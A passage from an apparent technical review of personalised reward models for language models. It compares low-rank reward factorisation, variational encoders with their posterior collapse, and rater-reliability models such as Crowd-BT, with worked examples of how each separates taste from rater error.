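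It is less clear how the fault affected the published results. The published 71.0% is far below 98%, and a pooled model could have used the brackets just as easily, yet the published pooled model got only 61.0%. Until someone repeats the original experiment with the fault removed, the PRISM figure is poor evidence that LoRe captures taste. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the PersonalLLM or Reddit tests.

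### PReF

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method called PReF. It differs from LoRe mainly in that the weights can be negative, training requires several raters to judge the same pairs, and the method selects the questions a new rater answers.

PReF trains a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs the K values of φ. Fitting this network and the raters' weights together is unstable, because the two are multiplied and the fit has many local optima. The researchers start with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the raters' recorded choices, which finds the low-rank table closest to them. They then maximise the usual log-likelihood, with a penalty on the sum of each rater's squared weights. Without the SVD start or the penalty, results varied much more between training runs.

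Once φ is fixed, finding a new rater's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns. PReF chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. After some answers, the information about the weights is roughly

H = Σ_s σ′(w · d_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI,

where d_s is the difference in φ between the two responses in question s, β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The factor σ′ is 0.25 when the model expects an even split but only 0.05 when the log-odds are 3, so a question whose answer is nearly certain adds little. PReF finds the combination of weights about which H contains the least information and generates two responses that differ mainly along it. With 15 questions chosen this way, it predicted preferences as well as it did with more than 40 random ones.

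Most of the tests used language models as raters. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits. They gave each rater two traits from different attributes, which makes 84 raters. In the second, they kept PRISM's prompts and responses but had language models role-play about 50 raters per prompt, because the real dataset lacks the overlap that PReF needs. With fewer than ten answers from a new rater, PReF beat a pooled model by 10 to 15% at predicting choices on both datasets. A separate model for each rater did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. On the 84 raters, PReF and the variational encoder of Poddar and colleagues did about equally well after five answers. After 20, PReF's personalised responses beat unpersonalised ones 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the encoder's.

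The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, each of whom made 30 comparisons. PReF estimated each volunteer's weights from the first 15, using shared functions learned entirely from the 84 simulated raters. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a standard response from GPT-4o and a version personalised to those weights, without being told that the task had changed. Volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

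This is encouraging evidence from real people, but it doesn't show that the weights captured individual taste. If most of the volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o writes by default, for example, shortening every answer would also have won most comparisons. A response personalised to another volunteer's weights would have been a better baseline than the default response.

### What a weight means

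It is tempting to call one column "conciseness" and read a rater's weight on it as how much they value concise answers. The data don't support that reading. Suppose φ₁ measures conciseness, φ₂ measures formality and a rater has weights (2, 1). Replace the two functions with their sum, φ₁ + φ₂, and their difference, φ₁ − φ₂, and give this rater the weights 1.5 and 0.5. The reward is then

1.5 (φ₁ + φ₂) + 0.5 (φ₁ − φ₂) = 2φ₁ + φ₂,

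exactly as before. The same substitution works for every rater at once. In general, for any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and each w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves every prediction unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = Vw_u. The data can determine each rater's whole reward function, up to its zero point, but not the separate columns or the weights on them.

PReF's penalty on squared weights doesn't remove this ambiguity, because rotating the columns and applying the matching rotation to the weights leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

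LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity either. For example, some raters may care only about φ₁ and others only about φ₂. If we replace the functions with 1.5φ₁ − 0.5φ₂ and 1.5φ₂ − 0.5φ₁, every rater's reward can still be written with valid weights, but these now lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Raters who care about only one of the original functions then appear to have mixed tastes, even though the model's predictions are the same.

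A developer who wants readable axes needs a rule for choosing them. Shenfeld and colleagues used principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and asked GPT-4 to label each one from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the attributes the researchers had planted. But the axes depend on who is in the sample. If the raters who like long answers also tend to like formal ones, the first axis will mix the two. A useful test of a label would be to change only the length of a response and check which scores change.

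### Why signs matter

Constraining the weights also limits which tastes the model can represent. Suppose K = 1 and the only shared function measures length. Someone who likes long answers needs a positive weight, and someone who likes short ones needs a negative weight. If weights can't be negative, the model must give every rater who cares about length the same preference. LoRe also requires each rater's weights to sum to one, so when K = 1, every rater's single weight is one. All raters then share one reward function, and the model is a pooled reward model.

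Eldagla and colleagues showed this on 60 simulated raters with known and often opposed tastes. With one column, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, about chance, while their own model, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. Adding a second column raised LoRe's accuracy to 88.8%. The second column can be the negative of the first. If the first column rewards length, a rater with weights (1, 0) likes long answers, one with (0, 1) likes short answers, and one with (0.5, 0.5) has no preference about length.

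In general, one extra column is enough to replace signed weights with non-negative weights that add up to one. With two signed columns, for example, each rater is a point in a plane. The corners of a triangle large enough to contain all the raters can serve as three new columns, and every rater is then a weighted average of those corners. The constraint therefore matters most when K, the number of columns, is small, and a developer might well keep K small to avoid fitting rater error.

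LoRe uses weights that are non-negative and add up to one. PReF does not, although *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods this way.

### How many comparisons each rater must make

*Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) studies a closely related problem in recommender systems. Each of N raters has a score for each item in a fixed list of M, and the table of scores has rank r. The paper proves that about r(1 + M/N) comparisons per rater are necessary and sufficient to predict the raters' preferences, ignoring constants and logarithms. The formula comes from dividing the table's roughly r(N + M) free parameters among the N raters.

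With rank 5, 1,000 raters and 10,000 items, the model needs 5 × (1 + 10,000/1,000) = 55 comparisons per rater. With 10,000 raters, it needs 10 per rater. Modelling each rater separately would take a number of comparisons that grows with the total number of items, here 10,000.

The sufficient number also includes a factor of log²(N + M), which is about 87 in the example with 1,000 raters and raises 55 to roughly 4,800. So 55 indicates the scale of the minimum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is enough. The error beyond the best possible fit shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

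Park and colleagues assume that Bradley–Terry noise is independent across answers, that raters are matched with items at random, and that no combination of rater and item comes up too often. PRISM is very far from meeting these sampling assumptions. If every comparison shows a rater two responses that nobody else sees, 19 comparisons per rater introduce 38 items per rater. The formula then requires about 39r comparisons per rater, where r is the rank, which exceeds the 19 available even at rank 1. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because each one adds two more items.

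Computing the shared functions from text avoids this problem, because the number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of responses. By the same rough count, LoRe has K × 4,096 unknowns in V and K more for each rater, or K(1 + 4,096/N) per rater. For K = 5, that is about 19 per rater with PRISM's 1,500 participants and about 11 with Community Alignment's 3,603 raters. PRISM's median rater made 19 comparisons, which would leave almost none to average out error, while Community Alignment's median of 67 leaves more. In LoRe's own PRISM experiment, with 643 training raters, even K = 2 would require about 15 comparisons per rater, and they had about four. The count is pessimistic, since the pretrained embedding already contains much information about what people like, but it is another reason for caution about the 71.0%.

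### More raters or more answers from each

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between raters and comparisons per rater. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed this choice for models that take the rater's identity as an input. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. For any given model, they bound the gap between its average loss on the sample and its average loss in the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ,

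gap ≤ (1/3m) [ g + √( g² + 18gm (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is how much the loss varies across one rater's answers, and V_between is how much the average loss varies between raters. Only V_within is divided by n, so more answers from the same people reduce the uncertainty from individual answers but can't show how the model would do on other people.

Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 100 raters who make 20 comparisons each, the bound is 0.044. Unlimited comparisons from those 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042. Spreading the same 2,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters lowers it to 0.016.

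The bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a new rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling as many raters as there are training examples, though they note that this may not be feasible. This would be a bad plan for separating taste from error, because with one answer per rater, recording identities is no better than collecting anonymous choices. The bound measures how well a sample represents the population, not how well one person's weights can be estimated. Estimating those weights takes repeated comparisons from the same person, so a sensible design needs many raters who each make at least a few times K comparisons.

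### When weights memorise error

With too few comparisons, a model can fit random choices as if they were preferences. Suppose K = 8 and a rater made five comparisons by tossing a coin. Fitting their weights means finding a w for which w · d_s is positive whenever the rater picked the first response and negative otherwise. This puts five conditions on eight unknowns, so unless the comparisons repeat one another, some w satisfies all of them however the coin landed. Doubling that w makes the five choices even more probable, so without a penalty the weights grow without limit and the model becomes certain about preferences that don't exist.

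A rater's weights can still fit errors when there are more answers than weights. If the differences d_s point in varied directions, signed weights can reproduce exactly half of all possible answer patterns when there are twice as many answers as weights, so 8 weights have a 50% chance of perfectly fitting 16 answers chosen by coin toss. The chance falls to 24% for 19 answers and is practically zero for 67, although the weights still shift towards some of the errors.

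Estimating a rater's weights depends on the number of informative answers, which can be much smaller than the number of comparisons. If every pair contrasts a long response with a short one, 30 answers constrain only one combination of weights, and the other seven remain free to fit the rater's slips. Pairs of near-identical responses, which are common in PRISM's later turns, have small values of d and provide little information about any of the weights.

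LoRe's constraint stops a rater's weights from growing, but its shared columns, which contain 32,768 adjustable numbers at K = 8, can memorise errors too. When Eldagla and colleagues trained LoRe on 200 raters from Community Alignment, it reproduced 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of held-out ones. Their own model, which penalises large reward functions, reached 72.5% in training and 67% on held-out choices. With a single column, LoRe had fewer numbers to memorise with and came within 0.4 points of the pretrained reward model's 64%.

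A penalty limits the damage from rater error but can't turn that error into information about taste. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from the personal part of their model's weights on either PRISM or Community Alignment. Lee and colleagues object that a single best-fitting weight vector looks equally certain whether it is based on five answers or 500, so they replace it with a probability distribution.

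### Conditioning on demographic traits

A coarser approach computes weights from traits such as age, country or religion instead of estimating them separately for each person. The developer records a rater's traits in a vector z_u and sets the weights to w_u = Bz_u, where B is a matrix fitted to data from all raters. Everyone with the same traits gets the same reward function. A new user fills in a form instead of comparing responses, and thousands of people can contribute to the estimate of each entry of B.

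Averaging over many people removes most of their individual errors, so demographic differences are comparatively easy to detect. They can be evidence of taste even when each rater answers only once. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large second group choose the long answer. With choices coded as ±1, the group averages are 0.2 and −0.2, and the variance between groups is 0.04. That variance can't exceed the variance between persons, so the persistent disagreement τ is at least 0.04. The inference fails only if the groups err in different ways, for example because one of them is reading in a second language and tends to pick the first response shown.

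But a lower limit of 0.04 is compatible with a τ of 1. If every rater has a firm view, knowing a rater's group raises the accuracy of predicting their choice from 50% to 60%, while knowing the individual would raise it to 100%. Traits can only capture the part of taste that follows group lines, so a model that relies on them counts the rest as error, even when raters would never change their answers.

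Adding more traits makes the groups smaller but brings back the earlier difficulty. Five traits with five values each make 3,125 combinations, over twice the number of PRISM's participants. Many raters will be the only person with their combination, so a model that can treat each combination separately can use the traits to identify them and memorise their individual errors.

People can also describe what they want directly. PRISM's participants each wrote instructions for how a chatbot should behave, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared these with weights PReF estimated from choices. Responses that followed the written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. This suggests that a few choices can guide personalisation better than a self-description. But language models made the choices and judged the results, and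 PReF had learned its shared reward functions from the same kind of simulated labels. This gave it an advantage it might not have with the participants themselves.

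## Inferring a rater's preferences with a variational encoder

With shared reward functions, a developer has to fit a separate set of weights for each new rater. A variational encoder instead computes the person term from a few of the rater's comparisons. Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) infers a range of plausible values for this term rather than one best guess, which should help when the comparisons are few or careless.

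### From comparisons to a latent code

VPL has an encoder, which describes the rater, and a decoder, which scores responses for that rater. With chatbot data, it works as follows:

1. The developer takes between one and eight comparisons by the same rater, called the context.
2. A pretrained language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair.
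3. An attention layer merges the pairs and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The code has 512 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the language model.
4. The model draws a latent code z from the normal distributions with those means and standard deviations.
5. The decoder takes z and the embedding of a new response, and outputs a reward r(x, y, z).

The standard Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two rewards into a choice probability. The developer trains the two networks together on comparisons from many raters. For a new rater, the developer only has to run the encoder on the context. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a later implementation that sets σ to zero at this stage so that the same context always gives the same code.

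### How the objective treats error

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each rater's choices, averaged over every code the rater might have. That average is too hard to compute, so VPL maximises a quantity that can't exceed its logarithm, called the evidence lower bound. For a rater with choices c₁ to cₙ, the objective is

E_z[ Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | z) ] − β · KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes for this rater, and p is the prior, a distribution over codes that is the same for every rater. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. With β = 1 this is the bound itself, but developers often choose a smaller β.

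The first term favours codes that make the rater's choices probable. It does nothing to separate taste from error, since a code that recorded every slip would make the slips probable too. The second term charges for codes that depart from the prior. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the charge before multiplying by β is

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

summed over the numbers in the code. It is zero if the encoder outputs the prior for everybody. Averaged over raters, it is at least as large as the amount of information that the codes contain about the raters' choices. β is therefore a price per unit of personal information.

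An example with both terms measured in bits shows how this affects error. Suppose a rater has made eight choices between long and short answers, and half the population prefers each kind. Without a code, the model gives each option a probability of one half, so each choice adds one bit to the prediction loss. If the rater always picks the long answer, a one-bit code meaning "long" saves all eight bits and adds a penalty of β. If the rater chooses at random each time, the code has to store all eight choices to save the same eight bits, and the penalty is 8β. When β is 1, storing the taste reduces the total loss by seven bits, while storing the random choices doesn't reduce it. At the same β, if a rater follows their taste 90% of the time, storing the taste saves 4.2 bits for a penalty of one bit, and also storing the slips saves another 3.8 bits but adds a penalty of 3.8.

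The divergence term can thus separate taste from error because one fact about a person's taste helps to predict many choices, while each slip has to be stored separately. This only works if β is in the right range. With β = 0.0001, the penalty for storing eight coin tosses is 0.0008 bits, which is too small to discourage storing them. If β is very high, the penalty for storing even the taste exceeds the improvement in prediction. Implementations usually average the log-likelihood over choices instead of summing it, in which case a β of 1/8 would have the effect that 1 has in this example.

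Poddar and colleagues used far lower values for text. They set β to 0.0001 for one dataset and to zero for the other, which removed the term's effect there. Another safeguard is to use the code to predict choices that the encoder hasn't received, because rater errors stored in the code don't help with those predictions. Their written algorithm scores the same comparisons that the encoder received. But in their text data, the encoder's comparisons come from a small pool of survey questions, and the choice to predict is usually not one that the encoder received.

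### Robots with different users

The first tests used simulated robots and users. In a maze, each user wanted the robot to go to one of two places, or one of ten in a harder version, and preferred whichever position was closer to that place. In another task, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two spots. In a third, a household robot had to put a bowl in one of five places, and each of five users ranked the places in a random order. A larger version had 100 users.

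Across five training runs per task, robots trained on rewards from VPL did what the user wanted more often than robots trained on rewards from a pooled model or a distributional head. In the maze, they came close to robots that had been given the right goal. With a pooled reward, the robot learned to go to the wrong place. The encoder could also be used to select the questions whose answers would narrow down the code most, which gave the same performance with half as many questions.

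In these experiments, VPL's rewards were much larger for some codes than for others, which made it harder to train a robot that serves many users and has to learn from all of their reward functions at once. For a user who never makes a mistake, scaling up the rewards always improves the fit, so the final scale depends on when training stops. With real raters, the scale would also depend on how consistently each one answers.

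The remedy is to replace each state's reward with a win rate: the probability that the user with a given code prefers that state to another, averaged over 1,000 states drawn from the data. The win rate always lies between 0 and 1 and amounts to a Borda count for one user. In the maze, it worked better than raw rewards and two simpler corrections. One of those corrections, dividing by the average reward, failed badly.

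Win rates reduce the effect of a rater's consistency but don't remove it. Suppose a consistent rater has rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for three responses, and an erratic rater has 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The gap between the best and worst responses is ten times as large for the consistent rater. If we convert the rewards to win rates within the set of three, counting a response's tie with itself as half a win, the gaps become 0.58 and 0.10, so the consistent rater's gap is still about six times as large.

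### Text with planted types

For language models, Poddar and colleagues built two datasets with predefined types of rater. In Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Both types of rater like birds most and rabbits least, but they rank dogs and cats in opposite orders. The context contains only choices between dogs and cats, so a single comparison is enough to identify a rater's type.

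The other dataset, UltraFeedback-P, uses responses that GPT-4 had scored on four qualities. Each simulated type of rater always picks the response with the higher score on one of these qualities. In the two-type version, one type prefers helpfulness and the other honesty, and the dataset keeps only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which they disagree. The four-type version adds truthfulness and instruction-following and drops the pairs on which all four types agree, which leaves about 7,500 per type.

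| Dataset and language model | Pooled | Distributional head | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, Llama 2 (7B) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

In the two-type data, the types always disagree, so a pooled model can't exceed 50% accuracy. VPL's 75% is therefore strong evidence that its codes contained the rater's type. But these raters never made errors, were never undecided, and each belonged to exactly one of the types built into the data.

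Two further tests are more relevant to rater error. In the first, all the choices came from the rater type that values honesty, so there were no differences of taste to find. VPL predicted 77.2% of held-out choices and the pooled model 77.0%, so the unnecessary code did not reduce accuracy. However, the choices followed fixed scores, so they contained little error for the code to store.

The second test flipped some of the answers in the context after training. VPL still beat the other models when 25% of the answers were wrong, and longer contexts made it more robust. At 50% it did no better than a pooled model. These results are roughly as expected for the two-type data, where every answer in the context points to one type or the other. With 25% of the answers wrong, a majority vote would identify the type 75% of the time from one answer, 84% from four and 93% from eight. The test shows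 that an encoder can average out slips once it has learned the types from clean data. It doesn't show whether an encoder can learn the types from raters who slip, which is harder.

### Posterior collapse

Variational models can suffer from posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the code and the encoder gives every rater the same one, leaving a pooled reward model. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) finds that this happens to VPL. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) also reports that VPL's codes collapsed in robot tasks longer and more complex than the original ones.

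Kim and Kim tested the encoder by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a rater's comparisons and giving it the result as if it came from a new person. The code should change if it depends on what the rater chose. On Pets, with a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the means in the code reversed their signs almost exactly and the standard deviations stayed the same. With an eight-billion-parameter version, neither changed.

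On UltraFeedback-P, plots of the codes showed all the types in one cluster. The researchers also counted active units, the share of numbers in the code whose mean varies noticeably between raters. With four types, this share was zero for both language models at all three values of β they tried, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. VPL's accuracy was then about 57%, the same as the pooled model's.

They suggest two causes. First, human feedback is noisy and text is hard to compress, so the code is unreliable early in training and the decoder learns to predict without it. Second, the decoder already has the whole prompt and response, which may be enough to predict most choices. The second cause is plausible for pairs on which the types agree. Their version of the two-type data probably contains many such pairs, because their pooled model reached 62% on it, which would be impossible if the types always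 disagreed.

The penalty on information was too small to explain the collapse. Telling four types apart takes two bits, which at a β of 0.000003 would add a penalty of 0.000006 bits. A later version of the model used its codes to gain 4.5 points of accuracy on these data, equivalent to roughly 0.02 bits per choice, or thousands of times the penalty. A useful code would therefore have more than offset its penalty, but training didn't find one. The training curves fit this account, since the codes varied between raters at first and then drifted to the prior. Once the decoder ignores the code, even a tiny penalty is enough to cause this drift, because varying the code no longer improves the predictions.

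Pets shows that collapse doesn't require noisy labels or difficult text. Its simulated raters make no mistakes, its sentences are simple, and the decoder can't predict a choice between a dog and a cat without knowing the rater's type. The code still failed to respond in the larger model. But VPL's accuracy with that model was 75%, compared with 61% for the pooled model, so either the code had not collapsed completely or the two results come from different training runs.

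### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim turned the pattern from the successful run into a training rule. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds a guidance loss that is lowest when reversing a rater's choices reverses the means and leaves the spreads alone:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + 0.1 × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)).

Here μ′ is the vector of means for the reversed choices, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the logarithms of the variances before and after the reversal. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term is therefore 1 if the encoder outputs the same nonzero means for both versions, and 0 if reversing the choices flips the sign of every mean.

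SPL also changes how the code is built and used. The encoder outputs an extra vector, which SPL splits into a part that changes sign when the choices are reversed and a part that doesn't. The first part shifts the code and the second stretches it, in two successive steps, so the codes no longer have to follow a normal distribution. The decoder then uses the code to rescale and shift the response's embedding, instead of taking the two side by side as input.

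| Dataset | Llama 3 version | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets | 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With SPL, 82% to 97% of the code's numbers were active on the UltraFeedback-P runs in this table. SPL beat the pooled model by 4 to 5 points with four types, but by only about one point with two. When the smaller model had just two to four comparisons per rater, its gain on the four-type data fell to 1.2 points.

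The guidance loss's contribution is less clear. With the larger model, removing it but keeping the other two changes lowered accuracy on four types by only 0.1 points, from 62.2% to 62.1%. With the smaller model, removing it lowered accuracy by three points. Using it alone, without the new way of building codes, did not prevent collapse in the larger model.

The mirroring rule also fits some populations better than others. In Pets, reversing every choice of a dog lover produces a cat lover, and the data includes cat lovers. Reversing the choices of someone who values helpfulness produces a person who prefers unhelpful answers, and UltraFeedback-P contains no such person. The rule is best understood as a way to make the encoder use the choices, and it needn't describe realistically how people differ.

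Kim and Kim also trained on noisy data, flipping 25% of the comparisons in the four-type dataset. With the smaller model, SPL's accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 61.4%. They probably left the test choices unflipped, since flipping a quarter of those too would have lowered accuracy to around 56%. This is better evidence about error than the earlier test, because the model had to learn the types from corrupted choices. But the flips were random and the dataset has over 100,000 training examples from just four types, so the errors could easily average out. Without the change to the decoder, accuracy fell to 58.1%, even though 80% of the code remained active.

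### Variational reward factorisation

Variational reward factorisation, from Lee and colleagues, combines an encoder with the low-rank form. The encoder outputs a normal distribution for each comparison in the context, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and combines them into one distribution for the rater:

1/σ² = Σᵢ 1/σᵢ² and μ = σ² Σᵢ μᵢ/σᵢ².

Comparisons with a smaller variance get more weight, and the rater's variance shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. With four equally informative comparisons, it is a quarter of what it would be with one.

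Each of the K shared reward functions also has its own normal distribution in the same space. A rater's weight on a function is larger the closer the function's distribution is to the rater's, and this distance depends on both the means and the standard deviations. The weights are non-negative and add up to one. Each weight is still a single number, and a rater with little data doesn't automatically get more even weights. If all the reward functions had the same standard deviations, the rater's standard deviations would add the same amount to every distance and have no effect on the weights.

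Uncertainty enters again when the model predicts a choice. Let dₖ be the reward difference between the two responses according to function k, and let m and v be the mean and variance of these differences, using the rater's weights. The predicted probability is

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) ),

where σ is the logistic function again. Suppose a rater puts equal weight on two functions, and one favours the first response by 3 while the other favours the second by 1. Then m is 1 and v is 4. The formula gives a probability of 65% instead of the 73% that m alone would give. During training, this reduces the influence of comparisons on which the rater's reward functions conflict.

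The table shows accuracy on raters who were not in the training data, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Pooled | Full method | Without the variance v | Without the divergence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting (simulated) | 90.5% | 95.1% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (150 training comparisons per rater) | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% | 58.1% | 60.8% |

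The full method also beat the deterministic factorisations it was compared with, while VPL did worse than the pooled model on all three datasets. On real raters the gains were 1.4 to 2 points, and individual runs varied by about half a point to a point. The full method's predicted probabilities on PRISM were better calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and actual frequencies of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model.

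Much of the gain on PRISM may not come from taste. The lead over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when the encoder had only one comparison by the new rater, and one choice reveals very little about a person. The lead may instead come from better shared reward functions. The encoder also receives the text of the prompt, and PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so it could infer something about a rater from the topic alone. Reversing the choices while leaving the text unchanged would show how much the encoder's code depends on what the rater chose.

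The rater's variance is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues intend it to cover both scarce data and diverse preferences. In their PRISM examples, a rater with three consistent comparisons had a spread of 0.75, and one with ten comparisons that pointed to five different styles had 0.56. More questions would help with the first rater but might not with the second, who may have broad tastes or be careless. The formula for combining comparisons doesn't itself account for contradictions. Two comparisons with means of 2 and −2 give the same variance as two with means of 2 and 2, so an inconsistent rater can get a wider spread only from the encoder's uncertainty about individual comparisons.

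### Lost taste and stored error

The code can collapse and lose the rater's taste, or it can hold so much information that it also records the rater's errors, which the decoder then treats as preferences. Preventing one failure can make the other more likely. Lowering β, for example, reduces the penalty for storing both taste and error. For variational reward factorisation, accuracy was highest at a β of 0.001 and lower at both 0 and 0.1.

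| | Code that holds taste | Collapsed code | Code that stores error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes when the rater's choices are reversed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predicts choices the encoder has received | Better than pooled | Same as pooled | Better than pooled |
| Predicts the same rater's other choices | Better than pooled | Same as pooled | Same or worse |

The swap test can reveal collapse, but it can't distinguish taste from error in the code. Suppose an encoder averages a rater's choices, counting a long answer as 1 and a short one as −1. Someone who always picks the long answer gets a code of 1, and reversing their choices gives −1. Someone who makes eight choices by coin toss gets a code that is typically about 0.27 away from zero, and reversing their choices also flips its sign. The code responds to the choices in both cases, although the second rater's choices don't reflect any taste.

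A better test for taste would be to split each rater's comparisons into two halves and compute a code from each. The first rater would get 1 both times, while the coin-tosser's two codes would be unrelated. A high count of active units can't replace this test. In Kim and Kim's two-type experiment, about 90% of the units in VPL's codes were active, yet its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the pooled model's.

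A code that stays the same across both halves may still describe something other than taste. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), the code adds one amount to the score of option A and another to the score of option B, whatever the responses contain. Such a code could capture a rater's habit of picking the first option, but it can't represent a preference for short answers.

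## Rater reliability, rating scales and shrinkage

The person terms in mixtures, shared reward functions and encoders describe what a rater favours. An older family of models gives everyone the same reward function and uses the person term to describe how reliably each rater follows it. These models treat all disagreement as error and estimate how much each rater contributes.

### Error rates without an answer key

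*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate, without knowing the true answers, how often the people who compile a patient's record make mistakes. In this model, each question has one true answer, each observer has their own error rates, and observers err independently of one another. The EM algorithm alternately estimates the true answers from the error rates and the error rates from the true answers.

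Agreement between observers makes this possible. Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose that an observer is equally likely to err in either direction. Two observers who are right with probabilities a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to

2 P(agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

With three observers, the three pairwise agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the first observer agrees with each of the others 74% of the time, and those two agree with each other 68% of the time, then the first observer's accuracy, a, satisfies (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64. The first observer is therefore right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 80% of the time.

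The same agreement rates would arise if the three observers were right 10%, 20% and 20% of the time and every true answer were reversed. The analyst can't rule this out from the data, and so has to assume that observers are right more often than wrong. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but when people choose between two chatbot answers, it is less clear that a correct choice exists.

### Crowd-BT

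Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, applied the idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each item one score and each rater u a number η between 0 and 1, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. If Δ is A's score minus B's, then

P(u prefers A to B) = η_u σ(Δ) + (1 − η_u) σ(−Δ).

With η = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) points out, about the same kind of model, that even such a rater sometimes picks the item with the lower score. With η = 0.5, the rater picks either item with probability one half whatever the scores are, so their choices have no influence on the ranking. Chen and colleagues call such a rater a spammer. With η = 0, the rater consistently reports the reverse of the true preference,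 and the model reverses each of their choices. This rater is called "malicious or poorly informed".

The method suits tasks with a right answer, such as ordering texts by reading difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that modelling rater quality improved the ranking on real data with a gold standard. Their procedure for choosing which rater should judge which pair reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labelling cost.

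Other models multiply the reward difference by a consistency factor γ for each rater:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ( γ_u Δ ).

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses models of this type as baselines. A rater with a very small γ answers almost at random, and their choices hardly move the fitted scores, because the slope of log σ(γΔ) with respect to Δ is γ σ(−γΔ), which is near zero when γ is.

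The two parameters describe different kinds of error. A rater with η = 0.88 slips on up to 12% of comparisons, however obvious they are. A rater with γ = 0.5 errs often on close pairs but rarely on obvious ones. When Δ is 2, the first rater picks the better response 79% of the time and the second 73%. When Δ is 8, the figures are 88% and 98%. Comparisons with large reward differences can therefore help distinguish occasional inattention from a generally weak response to the reward.

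### Minority taste as unreliability

Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer long answers and 30 prefer short ones, and that each rater follows their taste 90% of the time over many questions. The long answer wins 66% of comparisons, so a pooled reward model scores it log(66/34), or 0.66 units, higher than the short one.

To fit the 70 people who choose the long answer 90% of the time, Crowd-BT needs a reward gap Δ of at least log 9, or 2.2, because no value of η can raise the probability of that choice above σ(Δ). The 30 others get an η close to zero, so each of their choices of a short answer counts as evidence for long ones. The reward gap is more than three times the pooled model's. Training on these scores would push a language model toward long answers more strongly than if the developer had never recorded who the raters were.

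The table compares typical raters when Δ is 2.2 and γ can't be negative.

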